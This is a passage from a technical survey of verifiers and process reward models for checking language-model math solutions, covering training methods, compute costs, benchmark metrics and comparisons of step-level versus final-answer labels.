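PQM compares steps within one solution, but nothing in its loss ties the scores to the final result. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, object that this makes scores hard to compare between solutions. Their method, conditional reward modelling, predicts *h*ₜ, the probability that step *t* is wrong given that every earlier step was right. The chance that a solution never goes wrong is then

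S = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_T),

and this is also the solution's score. If the answer is right, the loss is −ln S. If it is wrong and the first wrong step is *z*, the loss is the sum of

−ln(1 − S) and −ln[ *h*_z × (1 − *h*₁) … (1 − *h*_(z−1)) ].

If *p*ₜ is written for 1 − *h*ₜ, S is the product that Lightman and colleagues used in 2023. The loss for right answers and the term that locates the error are then ordinary cross-entropy, except that they leave out the labels after the first error and sum over steps instead of averaging. Only −ln(1 − S) is new. It is never larger than the term that locates the error, because a first error at step *z* is one of the ways a solution can go wrong.

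An ablation by Zhang, Shan and colleagues supports this. They kept every final-answer label but varied how many wrong solutions had their first error marked. Choosing among 128 solutions per problem, a verifier built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 38.2% of MATH problems when no wrong solutions were marked, 47.6% when a tenth were and 56.6% when all were. Majority vote solved 44.8%. Linking the steps to the outcome didn't make up for missing step labels, although marking a tenth of the wrong solutions gave about half the gain of marking them all.

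In best-of-N, the new method improved only modestly on other verifiers trained on the same data. With those 128 candidates, PQM solved 55.8% and an ordinary step classifier 54.6%. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the step classifier was slightly ahead when both verifiers were built on a Llama model instead. The new method did better in beam search, which scores partial solutions as they are written and extends only the best ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples, it solved 64.1% of MATH problems, compared with 61.1% for PQM. It was also the best of three verifiers at ranking solutions to different problems on one scale, but on GSM-Plus its lead over the step classifier was tiny (0.850 against 0.845, where 1 is perfect).

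The method assumes that once a solution has gone wrong, it can't reach the right answer. It therefore treats every step of a solution with a right answer as correct, even in candidate C, which multiplies the number of dogs by the number of days. The assumption also excludes the possibility that a model notices its mistake and fixes it.

### Allowing for repairs

Reasoning models fix their own mistakes all the time. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore predict two numbers for each step. The *break* probability αₜ is the chance that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was valid. The *repair* probability βₜ is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. If *g*ₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t*, then

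*g*ₜ = *g*ₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − *g*ₜ₋₁)βₜ, starting from *g*₀ = 1.

Suppose a model working on the kennel problem adds 15 and 6, gets 20, and corrects this to 21 in the next step. Let the validity be 0.95 before the sum. If the wrong sum has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0, validity falls to 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. If the correction has a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.8, validity recovers to 0.095 × 0.98 + 0.905 × 0.8 = 0.82. Under a product, the score could never rise after the wrong sum. When every β is 0, the formula becomes the product of 1 − αₜ, which is the conditional model's S. The score for a whole solution is the validity after its last step.

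The link between steps lets the verifier learn from both step labels and final-answer labels. Step labels set the target for *g*ₜ at the steps that have them, and final-answer labels set the target at the end. Training to reduce an error in the final prediction then adjusts the break and repair probabilities at every step. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K's labelled solutions and three times as many solutions with only final-answer labels.

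This treats a right final answer as a sign that the reasoning is valid at the end. Gan and colleagues reduced the harm from exceptions by using data that a model judge had already filtered. A bigger difficulty is that PRM800K stops at the first error, so it contains hardly any repairs and the verifier has to learn about them mostly from final answers. To check that it had learned something about repairs, Gan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of steps. The verifier's repair scores were generally higher for real repairs than for errors that persisted.

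Their 4-billion-parameter verifier solved 74.4% of MATH problems in best-of-N, averaged over six generators and five pool sizes. An outcome verifier solved 73.9%, and a step classifier trained on both kinds of label solved 73.6%. The gains were again larger in beam search, where the method solved 72.2% of problems, averaged over MATH and a set of Chinese exam problems, compared with 69.3% for the step classifier. Without repairs it solved 68.9%, and without final-answer labels 59.7%. Most of the improvement over a verifier trained on step labels alone came from adding final-answer labels. Repairs added about 3 points in beam search and less than 1 in best-of-N.

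### Verifiers that write out their checking

The verifiers described so far in this section output only numbers. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version of the generative verifier that most later work builds on.

Their verifier is given a problem, a candidate solution, and an instruction to verify step by step. It generates an analysis, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and an answer. The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes", which is more informative than the word itself. The researchers trained it to predict the next token in example checks. They also added correct solutions to the training data, since learning to solve the problems may help a model verify solutions.

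Good example checks are hard to produce. A model can write them and a program can discard those with the wrong verdict, but a model that guesses is right half the time, so many bad checks remain. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues therefore showed the model a reference solution while it wrote the examples. They removed the reference before training, so the verifier learned to check without one.

One of their GSM8K examples shows what the written check can add. Tim buys a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 *each* before a 20% discount. A candidate solution applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A verifier that only outputs a score gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the bundle price, found the error and gave the solution 0.0015.

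That last figure is an average. The verifier writes several independent checks of the same solution, and its score is the mean probability of "Yes":

score = (1/*K*) Σ P("Yes" after check *k*), summed over k = 1, …, K.

If three checks give 0.02, 0.97 and 0.05, the score is 0.35, which is still low even though one check missed the error. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used 32 checks. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most of the checks make. In another of their examples, the solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. One check found the error, but the average was 0.438, so many of the others must have missed it.

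A 9-billion-parameter verifier choosing among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Although it was trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised the share of MATH problems solved from 28% to 44.6%. In these tests it beat score-only verifiers, verifiers trained with DPO, and prompted judges.

### Written checks for every step

The verifier in *Generative Verifiers* gives one verdict on the whole solution, while later ones judge every step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) takes a model that already writes long reasoning and fine-tunes it on synthetic checks. The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, used only 1% of the labels in PRM800K, or roughly 8,000. It beat score-only verifiers trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on part of GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by 4.5% on part of LiveCodeBench,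 a set of programming problems.

The small number of labels somewhat understates the resources behind ThinkPRM, because much of its skill comes from the starting model. Fine-tuning still matters. Khalifa and colleagues found that reasoning models prompted to act as judges often repeated themselves or looped until they ran out of space, without reaching a verdict, and that training on the synthetic checks greatly reduced this problem. ThinkPRM can also use extra computation to average several checks or review one it has already written.

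*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also has the verifier run code. For each step, the verifier writes an analysis and a short Python script that tests the step, reads the script's output, and then answers "Yes" or "No". This works well for steps that contain a calculation. Candidate B's arithmetic is all correct, so a script helps there only if the verifier writes one that counts the dogs.

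Zhao and colleagues also changed the rollout labels. They divided the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labeled the step correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 40% to 35% has a ratio of 0.875 and passes. A step that lowers it to 10% fails, although an ordinary hard label would accept it because some rollouts still succeed. They then discarded all solutions on which these labels disagreed with a model judge, which was about half of the total, and trained on the remaining 23,000 examples, all from MATH.

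When several of its verdicts were averaged, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beat the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter process verifier, which scores 78.3 on ProcessBench. The averaging seems to be necessary, since a table in *GPRM* (2026) lists the 7-billion-parameter model at 74.3. *GPRM* extends the format so that the evaluation of each step builds on the evaluations of earlier steps.

Fan and colleagues' TIPS verifier has the highest ProcessBench score of these successors, 85.2, and is trained without example checks.

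### What the checking costs

Written checks are expensive, and many comparisons leave the expense out. They give majority vote and the generative verifier the same number of candidates, and don't count the tokens that the verifier writes. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, redid the comparison at equal computation. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, and the same size of model writes both, then *S* solutions with *V* checks each cost

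*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*),

measured in solutions. Their fine-tuned verifier could write checks twice as long as the solutions, so λ was 2. One candidate with 32 checks then costs as much as 65 candidates with none.

Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator and, after fine-tuning, as the verifier, on 128 MATH problems. Measured by the number of solutions sampled, the verifier looked efficient, matching majority vote with a quarter as many. Measured by computation, it needed 8 times as much as majority vote to reach the same accuracy. It needed 128 times as much to beat majority vote's best result by 3.8%, a gain of only a handful of problems. The pattern held for Qwen models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

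This is strong evidence against using written checks when computation is limited, at least when answers are easy to compare and count. However, majority vote stops improving at around 128 solutions, so a developer with computation left over has to use it for something else. The verifier also helped most on the hardest problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. Singhi and colleagues found that as available computation grows, the number of solutions should increase 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks.

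In one comparison, Khalifa and colleagues held the token budget fixed, and ThinkPRM beat a prompted judge by 7.2% on part of ProcessBench. Since both write long checks, the result shows that training improves the checks. It doesn't show whether using those tokens to generate more candidate solutions would help more.

A score-only verifier is an alternative that takes less computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues for it because it needs only one pass over each candidate, and the computation saved can be used for more candidates. Estimates of the saving vary widely. In figures that Liu and colleagues collected, one generative model took 92.5 seconds per thousand samples and its score-only counterpart took 18.7, about a fifth as long. Another comparison found that the generative verifier produced about 900 output tokens and the score-only verifier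 produced one. Counting output tokens exaggerates the difference, because a score-only verifier still has to read the whole solution.

Liu and colleagues suggest using a score-only verifier to rank the candidates and a generative one to check those that are uncertain or near the top. If a check is twice as long as a solution, generating 64 candidates and checking each one eight times takes as much compute as generating 64 × (1 + 8 × 2) = 1,088 solutions. Checking only the top four reduces this to 64 + 4 × 8 × 2 = 128, plus one quick scoring pass over each candidate, but a correct solution that the score-only verifier ranks fifth or lower is lost.

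## Measuring how good a verifier is

Accuracy, the most obvious measure of a verifier, is the share of its verdicts that are right. It depends heavily on how many of the solutions are correct. For *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 solutions to olympiad problems, and human experts found only 4 of them fully correct. A program that rejected every solution would be 94% accurate on this set. A program that accepted every solution would be just as accurate on a set where 94% of them were correct.

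### True positive and true negative rates

Two rates avoid this problem. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct solutions accepted, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions rejected. A program that rejects everything has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates, so any program that gives every solution the same verdict gets 0.5. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses these measures to study general-purpose models prompted as judges, but they work just as well for trained verifiers.

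Most trained verifiers output a score, so researchers have to choose the threshold above which a solution or step passes. A higher threshold lowers the TPR and raises the TNR. Gan and colleagues treat the reasoning as valid when its score is at least 0.5. *ProcessBench* tunes the threshold on its own GSM8K problems, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tunes it on ProcessBench's MATH problems. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also picks the best way of turning scores into verdicts for each model. Tuning a threshold on test problems makes the result on those problems look slightly better than it would on new ones. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of step checking in logic and science, avoids this by using separate development problems for each field.

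Both rates also depend on what counts as correct. Candidate C for the kennel problem wrongly multiplies dogs by days but still gets the right answer, 147. If the verifier accepts it, the TPR rises when the labels come from final answers, but the TNR falls when they come from someone who read the reasoning.

### How many accepted solutions are correct

A developer who uses a verifier to filter solutions mostly wants to know how many of the accepted ones are correct. Suppose a generator writes *N* solutions and its solve rate is *p*. Of the *pN* correct solutions, the verifier accepts *pN* · TPR. Of the (1 − *p*)*N* wrong ones, it accepts (1 − *p*)*N* · (1 − TNR). Dividing the correct accepted solutions by all the accepted ones cancels *N* and gives

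share correct = *p* · TPR / ( *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) ).

For a verifier with both rates at 0.9, 1,000 solutions would turn out like this:

| Solve rate | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The verifier is equally good in every row, but at a solve rate of 5%, most of the solutions it accepts are wrong because there are 19 wrong solutions for every correct one.

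The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted solution is correct are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × TPR / (1 − TNR).

With both rates at 0.9, the second factor is 9, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, and 32% of accepted solutions are correct. Raising the TPR to 1.0 increases the factor only to 10 and the share of correct solutions to 34%. Raising the TNR to 0.99 instead increases the factor to 90 and the share to 83%. When correct solutions are rare, a verifier's usefulness as a filter therefore depends mainly on the share of wrong solutions it accepts.

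Zhou and colleagues subtract the solve rate from this share and call the result the verification gain. With both rates at 0.9, the gain is 27 percentage points at a solve rate of 5%, 40 points at 50% and only 4 points at 95%, where there is little left to improve. They calculate the share for each problem and then average across problems, using the solve rate as the share for any problem on which the verifier rejects everything.

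The two rates in the formula have to be measured with the same generator and the same kind of problem as the solve rate, because both rates depend on the generator and the kind of problem.

### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

TPR and TNR for whole solutions don't measure whether a verifier can locate a mistake. ProcessBench, from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests this. It contains 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. For each of the four datasets, half of the solutions have the right final answer.

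The generators divided their solutions into steps very differently, so the team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reformat them with one paragraph per complete reasoning step. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. A step could be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept, or a missing condition or justification. The experts could see reference solutions, because without them they often hesitated over olympiad problems. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few experts agreed.

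The verifier has to name the same step or state that there is none, and its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. On the GSM8K problems, a verifier trained on the human labels in PRM800K found the first error in 53.1% of faulty solutions and accepted 95.3% of correct ones, so

F1 = 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2.

The ordinary average would be 74.2. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, and it is 0 for a verifier that accepts everything. The overall ProcessBench score is the plain average of the four F1 scores. (Elsewhere, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different quantity. *Hard2Verify* calls the ProcessBench version "balanced F1" to avoid confusion.)

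A verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions can be far below its TNR because it must name the exact step. In *Hard2Verify*, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B labelled every step of each solution. Based on these labels, its balanced F1 was 83.3 for detecting whether a solution contained any error, but 57.8 for identifying the first wrong step.

*Hard2Verify* treats 50 as the level of random guessing for all its tasks, which is right for a yes-or-no verdict but too high for finding the step with the error. Suppose a program flips a coin to decide whether a nine-step solution has an error and, if it decides there is one, picks a step at random. It would be right on 50% of correct solutions and about 6% of faulty ones, for an F1 of about 10. A verifier that scores 37 on this task is therefore weak, but much better than chance.

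Small differences in ProcessBench scores may be due to chance. The 53.1% above was measured on 207 faulty solutions, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

### PRMBench and Hard2Verify

ProcessBench has one label per solution and doesn't distinguish kinds of error, so Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* to label each step and separate errors by type. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular mistakes, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition, or a theorem that doesn't apply. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found the changes correct and reasonable in over 92% of them.

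The PRMBench score combines an F1 score for recognising correct steps with another for recognising wrong ones. In early 2025, people scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8. Many verifiers accepted far too many wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, correctly classified 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones.

PRMBench has two weaknesses. First, it counts redundant steps as errors even if they are true. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.9 on the categories about soundness but only 54.6 on those about redundancy and circular reasoning. Part of that gap is probably because it was trained to judge whether steps were correct, not whether they were needed. Second, the benchmark's errors are artificial, and *Hard2Verify* argues that errors a model inserts on request may not resemble those that generators make on their own.

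*Hard2Verify* contains only naturally occurring mistakes, and most of its problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Scores were much lower than on ProcessBench. The Qwen team's largest verifier dropped from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, dropped from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 was best at finding the first error, scoring 69.7, and reached 75.7 when it labelled every step first.

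The weaker models failed because they accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1, for instance, had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a balanced F1 of 24.7 when it judged single steps. Only rates of about 98% and 14% have that average and harmonic mean, so it must have accepted almost every correct step and caught about one wrong step in seven, an imbalance that balanced accuracy alone would not have shown.

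### Scores in 2026

The table puts several newer scores next to older ones. A dash marks a missing score.

| Verifier | Year | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 2024 | 87.9 | 68.8 | – |
| Qwen team, 72 billion parameters | 2025 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 2025 | – | – | 69.7 |
| *GPRM*, 14 billion parameters | 2026 | 75.8 | 74.6 | – |
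| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | 2026 | 85.2 | – | – |

Progress on ProcessBench was uneven between 2025 and 2026, despite the high score of Fan and colleagues' TIPS verifier. In Gan and colleagues' September 2026 comparison, the Qwen team's 2025 verifier still had the best overall score. A ProcessBench score in the eighties is weak evidence of how well a verifier would do on harder material, since models from 2024 or earlier wrote all of the benchmark's solutions.

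*GPRM* has the highest PRMBench score in the table, 74.6, but the last stage of its training used PRM800K, the source of the PRMBench solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every verifier trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results, a rule that would also exclude *GPRM*.

*GPRM* also reads the steps that come after the one it is judging. Without those later steps, a 4-billion-parameter version's ProcessBench score dropped from 72.3 to 56.3. The higher score fairly measures how well GPRM checks finished solutions. To judge an unfinished solution, GPRM first needs a model to complete it, which used 72% more tokens in its developers' search experiment.

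### What best-of-N measures

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems for which the verifier's top-ranked candidate has the right final answer. Developers care about this result directly, and measuring it requires no step labels. It also requires no threshold, because only the order of the scores matters.

A verifier's accuracy at picking solutions is hard to interpret without knowing how good the sampled solutions were. *GPRM* sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks. The average accuracy of a single sample was 41.0%, and coverage was 61.4%, so a perfect verifier could have gained 20.4 points. Its verifier reached 51.0%, achieving 49% of the possible gain. Majority vote, which uses no verifier, reached 48.0%, achieving 34%. Of seven older process verifiers tested the same way, only one beat majority vote.

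Easy problems barely separate good verifiers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team drew eight solutions per GSM8K problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Majority vote was right 96.7% of the time, and coverage was 98.1%. Every verifier they tried scored between 95.4% and 97.9%, including some that were very poor at finding errors.

### How best-of-N can flatter a verifier

Zhang and colleagues identified three ways in which best-of-N results can make a process verifier look better than it is at checking reasoning.

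First, best-of-N gives full credit for faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer, which is common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A verifier that correctly rejected all such solutions would have a TPR of at most 48% on the Omni-MATH set, as measured by final-answer labels. It can also score lower in best-of-N than a verifier that misses the wrong steps.

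Many verifiers miss a wrong step when the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind. The original *Math-Shepherd* verifier located the first error in about 14% of them, a verifier trained on PRM800K in 33%, and the Qwen team's own verifiers in 56% and 66%. These percentages pool all 521 solutions, whereas the paper averages the results from the four problem sets, which gives seven GSM8K solutions the same weight as 259 from Omni-MATH. For Skywork-PRM-7B, the paper's average is 27.8%, but the pooled figure is only about 17%.

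The third concern is which step a verifier scores lowest. That step has the most influence on a solution's ranking if developers multiply the step scores or take the minimum. Four of the open verifiers gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimising these process verifiers for best-of-N had made them behave like outcome verifiers.

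The pattern suggests that cause but doesn't establish it. Some solutions do go wrong at the end, as candidate B does. We would also expect a verifier trained on rollouts to give its lowest score there whenever the answer is wrong, because by then there is no chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that ranking solutions by the last score alone worked best for verifiers trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human or model judgements. So the rule for combining scores can also change a best-of-N result, even with the same verifier.

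The team's clearest evidence that best-of-N misses something comes from two of its own 72-billion-parameter models. An outcome verifier and a process verifier scored almost the same in best-of-8, at 68.9% and 69.3%, but on ProcessBench they scored 38.9 and 78.3. The ProcessBench gap is unsurprising because the outcome verifier had never learned to score partial solutions, but no one could have predicted it from the best-of-8 scores.

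Song and colleagues compared seven verifiers on PRMBench and in best-of-8 and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (−0.05). Best-of-8 barely separated the verifiers, with all results within 2.4 points of each other, while their PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5. With such a narrow spread and so few verifiers, the low correlation isn't enough to conclude that the two abilities are unrelated.

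### A procedure for judging a verifier

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends always reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy.

1. **Choose the generators first.** Sample solutions from the model whose work the verifier will check, and from at least two others, including a stronger one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, for example, uses three generators from different families, though all of them are small. Report each one's solve rate on the test problems.
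2. **Fix the threshold and the scoring rule on separate problems.** Then leave both alone during the test.
3. **Report TPR and TNR separately for each generator.** Use them to calculate the share of accepted solutions that are correct at that generator's solve rate. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions is fine for measuring the rates, but the share of correct solutions among those accepted in such a set will be too high for any generator that solves fewer than half of the problems.
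4. **Test the verifier on finding errors.** Give the accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions as well as the F1, and add a separate figure for faulty solutions with right answers. ProcessBench allows comparison with older verifiers, and *Hard2Verify* is closer to the work of recent models. Check that the training data doesn't overlap with the test. The survey also warns that a test is circular if the final judge comes from the same model family as the judge that supplied the training reward, and the same goes for a judge that supplied the training labels.
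5. **Run best-of-N next to its baselines.** Report single-sample accuracy, majority vote and coverage on the same candidates, with the number of problems. If the verifier writes out its checks, also give majority vote the extra samples that the same computation would buy. A verifier that can't beat majority vote on these terms may still be worth using to find errors, but it isn't helping to choose answers.

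## Do step labels make a better verifier than final-answer labels?

Step labels cost far more than final-answer labels, so they are worth collecting only if they produce a noticeably better verifier. The main experiments had mixed results. DeepMind found almost no difference in 2022, OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels in 2023, and a comparison across 14 subjects in 2025 found no advantage. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the number and quality of the step labels differed greatly between experiments.

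### The case for each kind of label

The main argument for step labels is that they help with *credit assignment*, which means working out which part of a solution made it fail. Candidate B for the kennel problem has two correct calculations, followed by a total that leaves out three dogs. Its final-answer label is "wrong", so a verifier has to train on many other solutions that contain similar steps and succeed before it can learn that the first two steps are harmless. Step labels would mark the third step as the error directly.

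*The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalizes this limit. Without step labels, a learner can tell whether a step is valid only if valid and invalid versions of the step lead to right answers at different rates. The learner therefore can't detect a mistake that never changes the final answer, however many final-answer labels it has.

Lightman and colleagues add that credit assignment is harder on harder problems. When most solutions contain an error somewhere, a verifier learns little from another solution labeled wrong. Suppose a generator solves a problem 5% of the time, and each wrong solution has ten steps, all equally likely to contain the first error. A final-answer label then carries 0.29 bits of information on average. Marking the first error adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for every wrong solution, which raises the average to about 3.4 bits per solution, or 12 times as much.

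The argument for final-answer labels is that step labels provide 12 times as much information but take far more than 12 times as much work to collect. A person can take five minutes to read a ten-step solution, and a program can check thousands of answers in that time. Final-answer labels are also rarely wrong when the answers are easy to compare, and they measure whether the final answer is correct, which is exactly how best-of-N is scored.

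Theoretical results are mixed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) concludes that outcome labels have no inherent statistical disadvantage if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that for solutions with *n* steps, step labels can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor that grows like *n* / ln *n*, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The proof uses *n* generators that are right equally often, each with a weakness at a different step. Their final answers look the same, so only step labels can tell them apart.

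The two results are compatible, because the earlier one still allows a gap that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Even if the factor of 6.7 holds in practice, step labels are the better choice only when labelling all the steps of a solution costs less than about seven times as much as checking its answer, and human labelling costs far more than that.

### GSM8K in 2022: almost no difference

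Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of labels. A 70-billion-parameter generator, fine-tuned on human solutions, produced 96 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. They grouped the solutions by final answer, added up the verifier's scores in each group, and returned the highest-scoring solution from the group with the highest total. For solutions with correct answers, annotators also checked whether the reasoning was sound.

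| How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both verifiers were much better than majority vote, but the differences between them are too small to mean much. The 0.7-point gap in final-answer accuracy is about nine problems out of 1,319. The figures for faulty reasoning are averages over annotators who often disagreed. Counting only the faults that both annotators saw gives 0.6% for the outcome verifier and 0.5% for the process verifier, while counting any fault that either saw gives 8.3% and 6.5%. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, which neither verifier had trained on, the outcome verifier did slightly better, with 65.4% of its answers wrong against 67.7% for the process verifier.

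A later survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites this result as evidence that step-level supervision "substantially outperforms" outcome-level supervision.

The process verifier in this comparison was also trained on both kinds of label. The researchers had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started it from the weights of the outcome verifier, which had been trained on about 680,000 solutions with final-answer labels. The comparison therefore shows only that adding a small number of step labels to a large number of final-answer labels changed little.

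Uesato and colleagues also compared the outcome verifier's verdict after each step of 162 solutions with both kinds of label. Its verdicts agreed with the step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the verifier to learn than working out the answer internally.

Part of this result has a simpler explanation. Candidate B's first calculation is correct, but its final-answer label is "wrong" because B later leaves out three dogs. A verifier that has read only the first calculation has no evidence of that mistake, so its best guess will often match the step label. But the researchers found the same pattern in the verdicts after the last step, which this can't explain because the verifier has by then read the whole solution. At that point, the two labels differ only when faulty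 reasoning reaches a right answer, so the outcome verifier must have rejected more of those solutions than it accepted.

Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this. An outcome verifier can stand in for a process verifier only if checking the written steps is easier than computing the answer without them, and if wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The second condition fails on olympiad problems like those in Omni-MATH, where experts checking solutions for *ProcessBench* found a wrong step in about half of those with right answers.

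The verifiers also performed about equally well when the researchers used them to train generators. In each round, the researchers sampled many solutions, kept the best ones and fine-tuned the generator on them. For the generator that had already learned from human solutions, training with the outcome verifier led to 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty reasoning, and training with the process verifier led to 12.9% and 3.8%.

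The difference was much larger between using a verifier and using the final answers directly. The researchers started from a model given only five worked examples. When they trained the generator on every solution with a right answer, 12.4% of its right answers had faulty reasoning. When they trained it on the solutions that an outcome verifier scored highest, 5.5% did. Both methods relied on final-answer labels, but the verifier's scores more closely reflected whether the reasoning was sound.

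### MATH in 2023: a clear lead for step labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. They fine-tuned both verifiers from GPT-4 and used each to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem for 500 MATH problems. The process verifier did better at every number of candidates, and its lead widened as candidates were added. The outcome verifier was only slightly better than majority vote.

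The process verifier outperformed the outcome verifier on both easy and hard problems. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome verifier, unlike the process verifier, got slightly worse as the number of candidates increased, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores too highly.

This result alone doesn't show that step labels caused the improvement, because OpenAI trained the two verifiers on different solutions. The process verifier's training set was PRM800K, whose 75,000 solutions are mostly wrong ones chosen because they looked convincing. The outcome verifier's training set had 100 random solutions per problem, making it more than ten times as large, and didn't overlap with PRM800K. The choice of solutions could explain the improvement, but the process verifier had far fewer of them, and adding the PRM800K solutions to the outcome verifier's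 training data didn't help.

To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computation. Their large process verifier took the place of human labellers, which let them label the same solutions in three ways:

- **Step labels.** The large verifier judged each step, up to the first one it considered wrong. A step counted as wrong if the verifier gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative.
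- **Whole-solution labels from the large verifier.** A solution counted as correct only if every step passed.
- **Final-answer labels.** A solution counted as correct if its answer matched the reference.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained small verifiers on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and tested each one by having it choose among 500 candidate solutions per problem. Step labels gave the best results at every training-set size. Whole-solution labels from a larger verifier came second, noticeably ahead of final-answer labels.

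The experiment separates two advantages of step labels. Whole-solution labels beat final-answer labels because they don't give credit to faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer. Step labels do better still because they also mark where the error is, and this further gain is good evidence for the credit-assignment argument.

Lightman and colleagues consider the whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline, because correct answers reached through faulty reasoning may be unusually common in MATH, but they leave the choice to the reader. Producing those labels requires someone or something to check every step, so the comparison with final-answer labels matters more to a developer deciding what to collect. Step labels have a larger advantage in that comparison.

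The experiment has two limits. It matches the verifiers by number of training solutions, not by labelling cost. Its step labels also come from a language model similar to the ones it trained, and such labels may be easier for a small model to learn than human judgements.

### New exam questions

Lightman and colleagues also tested their large verifiers on recent exams that the models couldn't have seen in pretraining. The questions came from three Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC mathematics competitions. Each verifier chose among 100 solutions per question.

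| Exam | Questions | Outcome verifier | Process verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

(The text of the paper gives the total as 224 questions, but the numbers for the individual exams add up to 234.)

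The process verifier scored highest on every exam and solved about 21 more questions overall than the outcome verifier. The outcome verifier did worse than majority vote on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the process verifier learned something that carries over to physics and chemistry.

### Why the two early results differ

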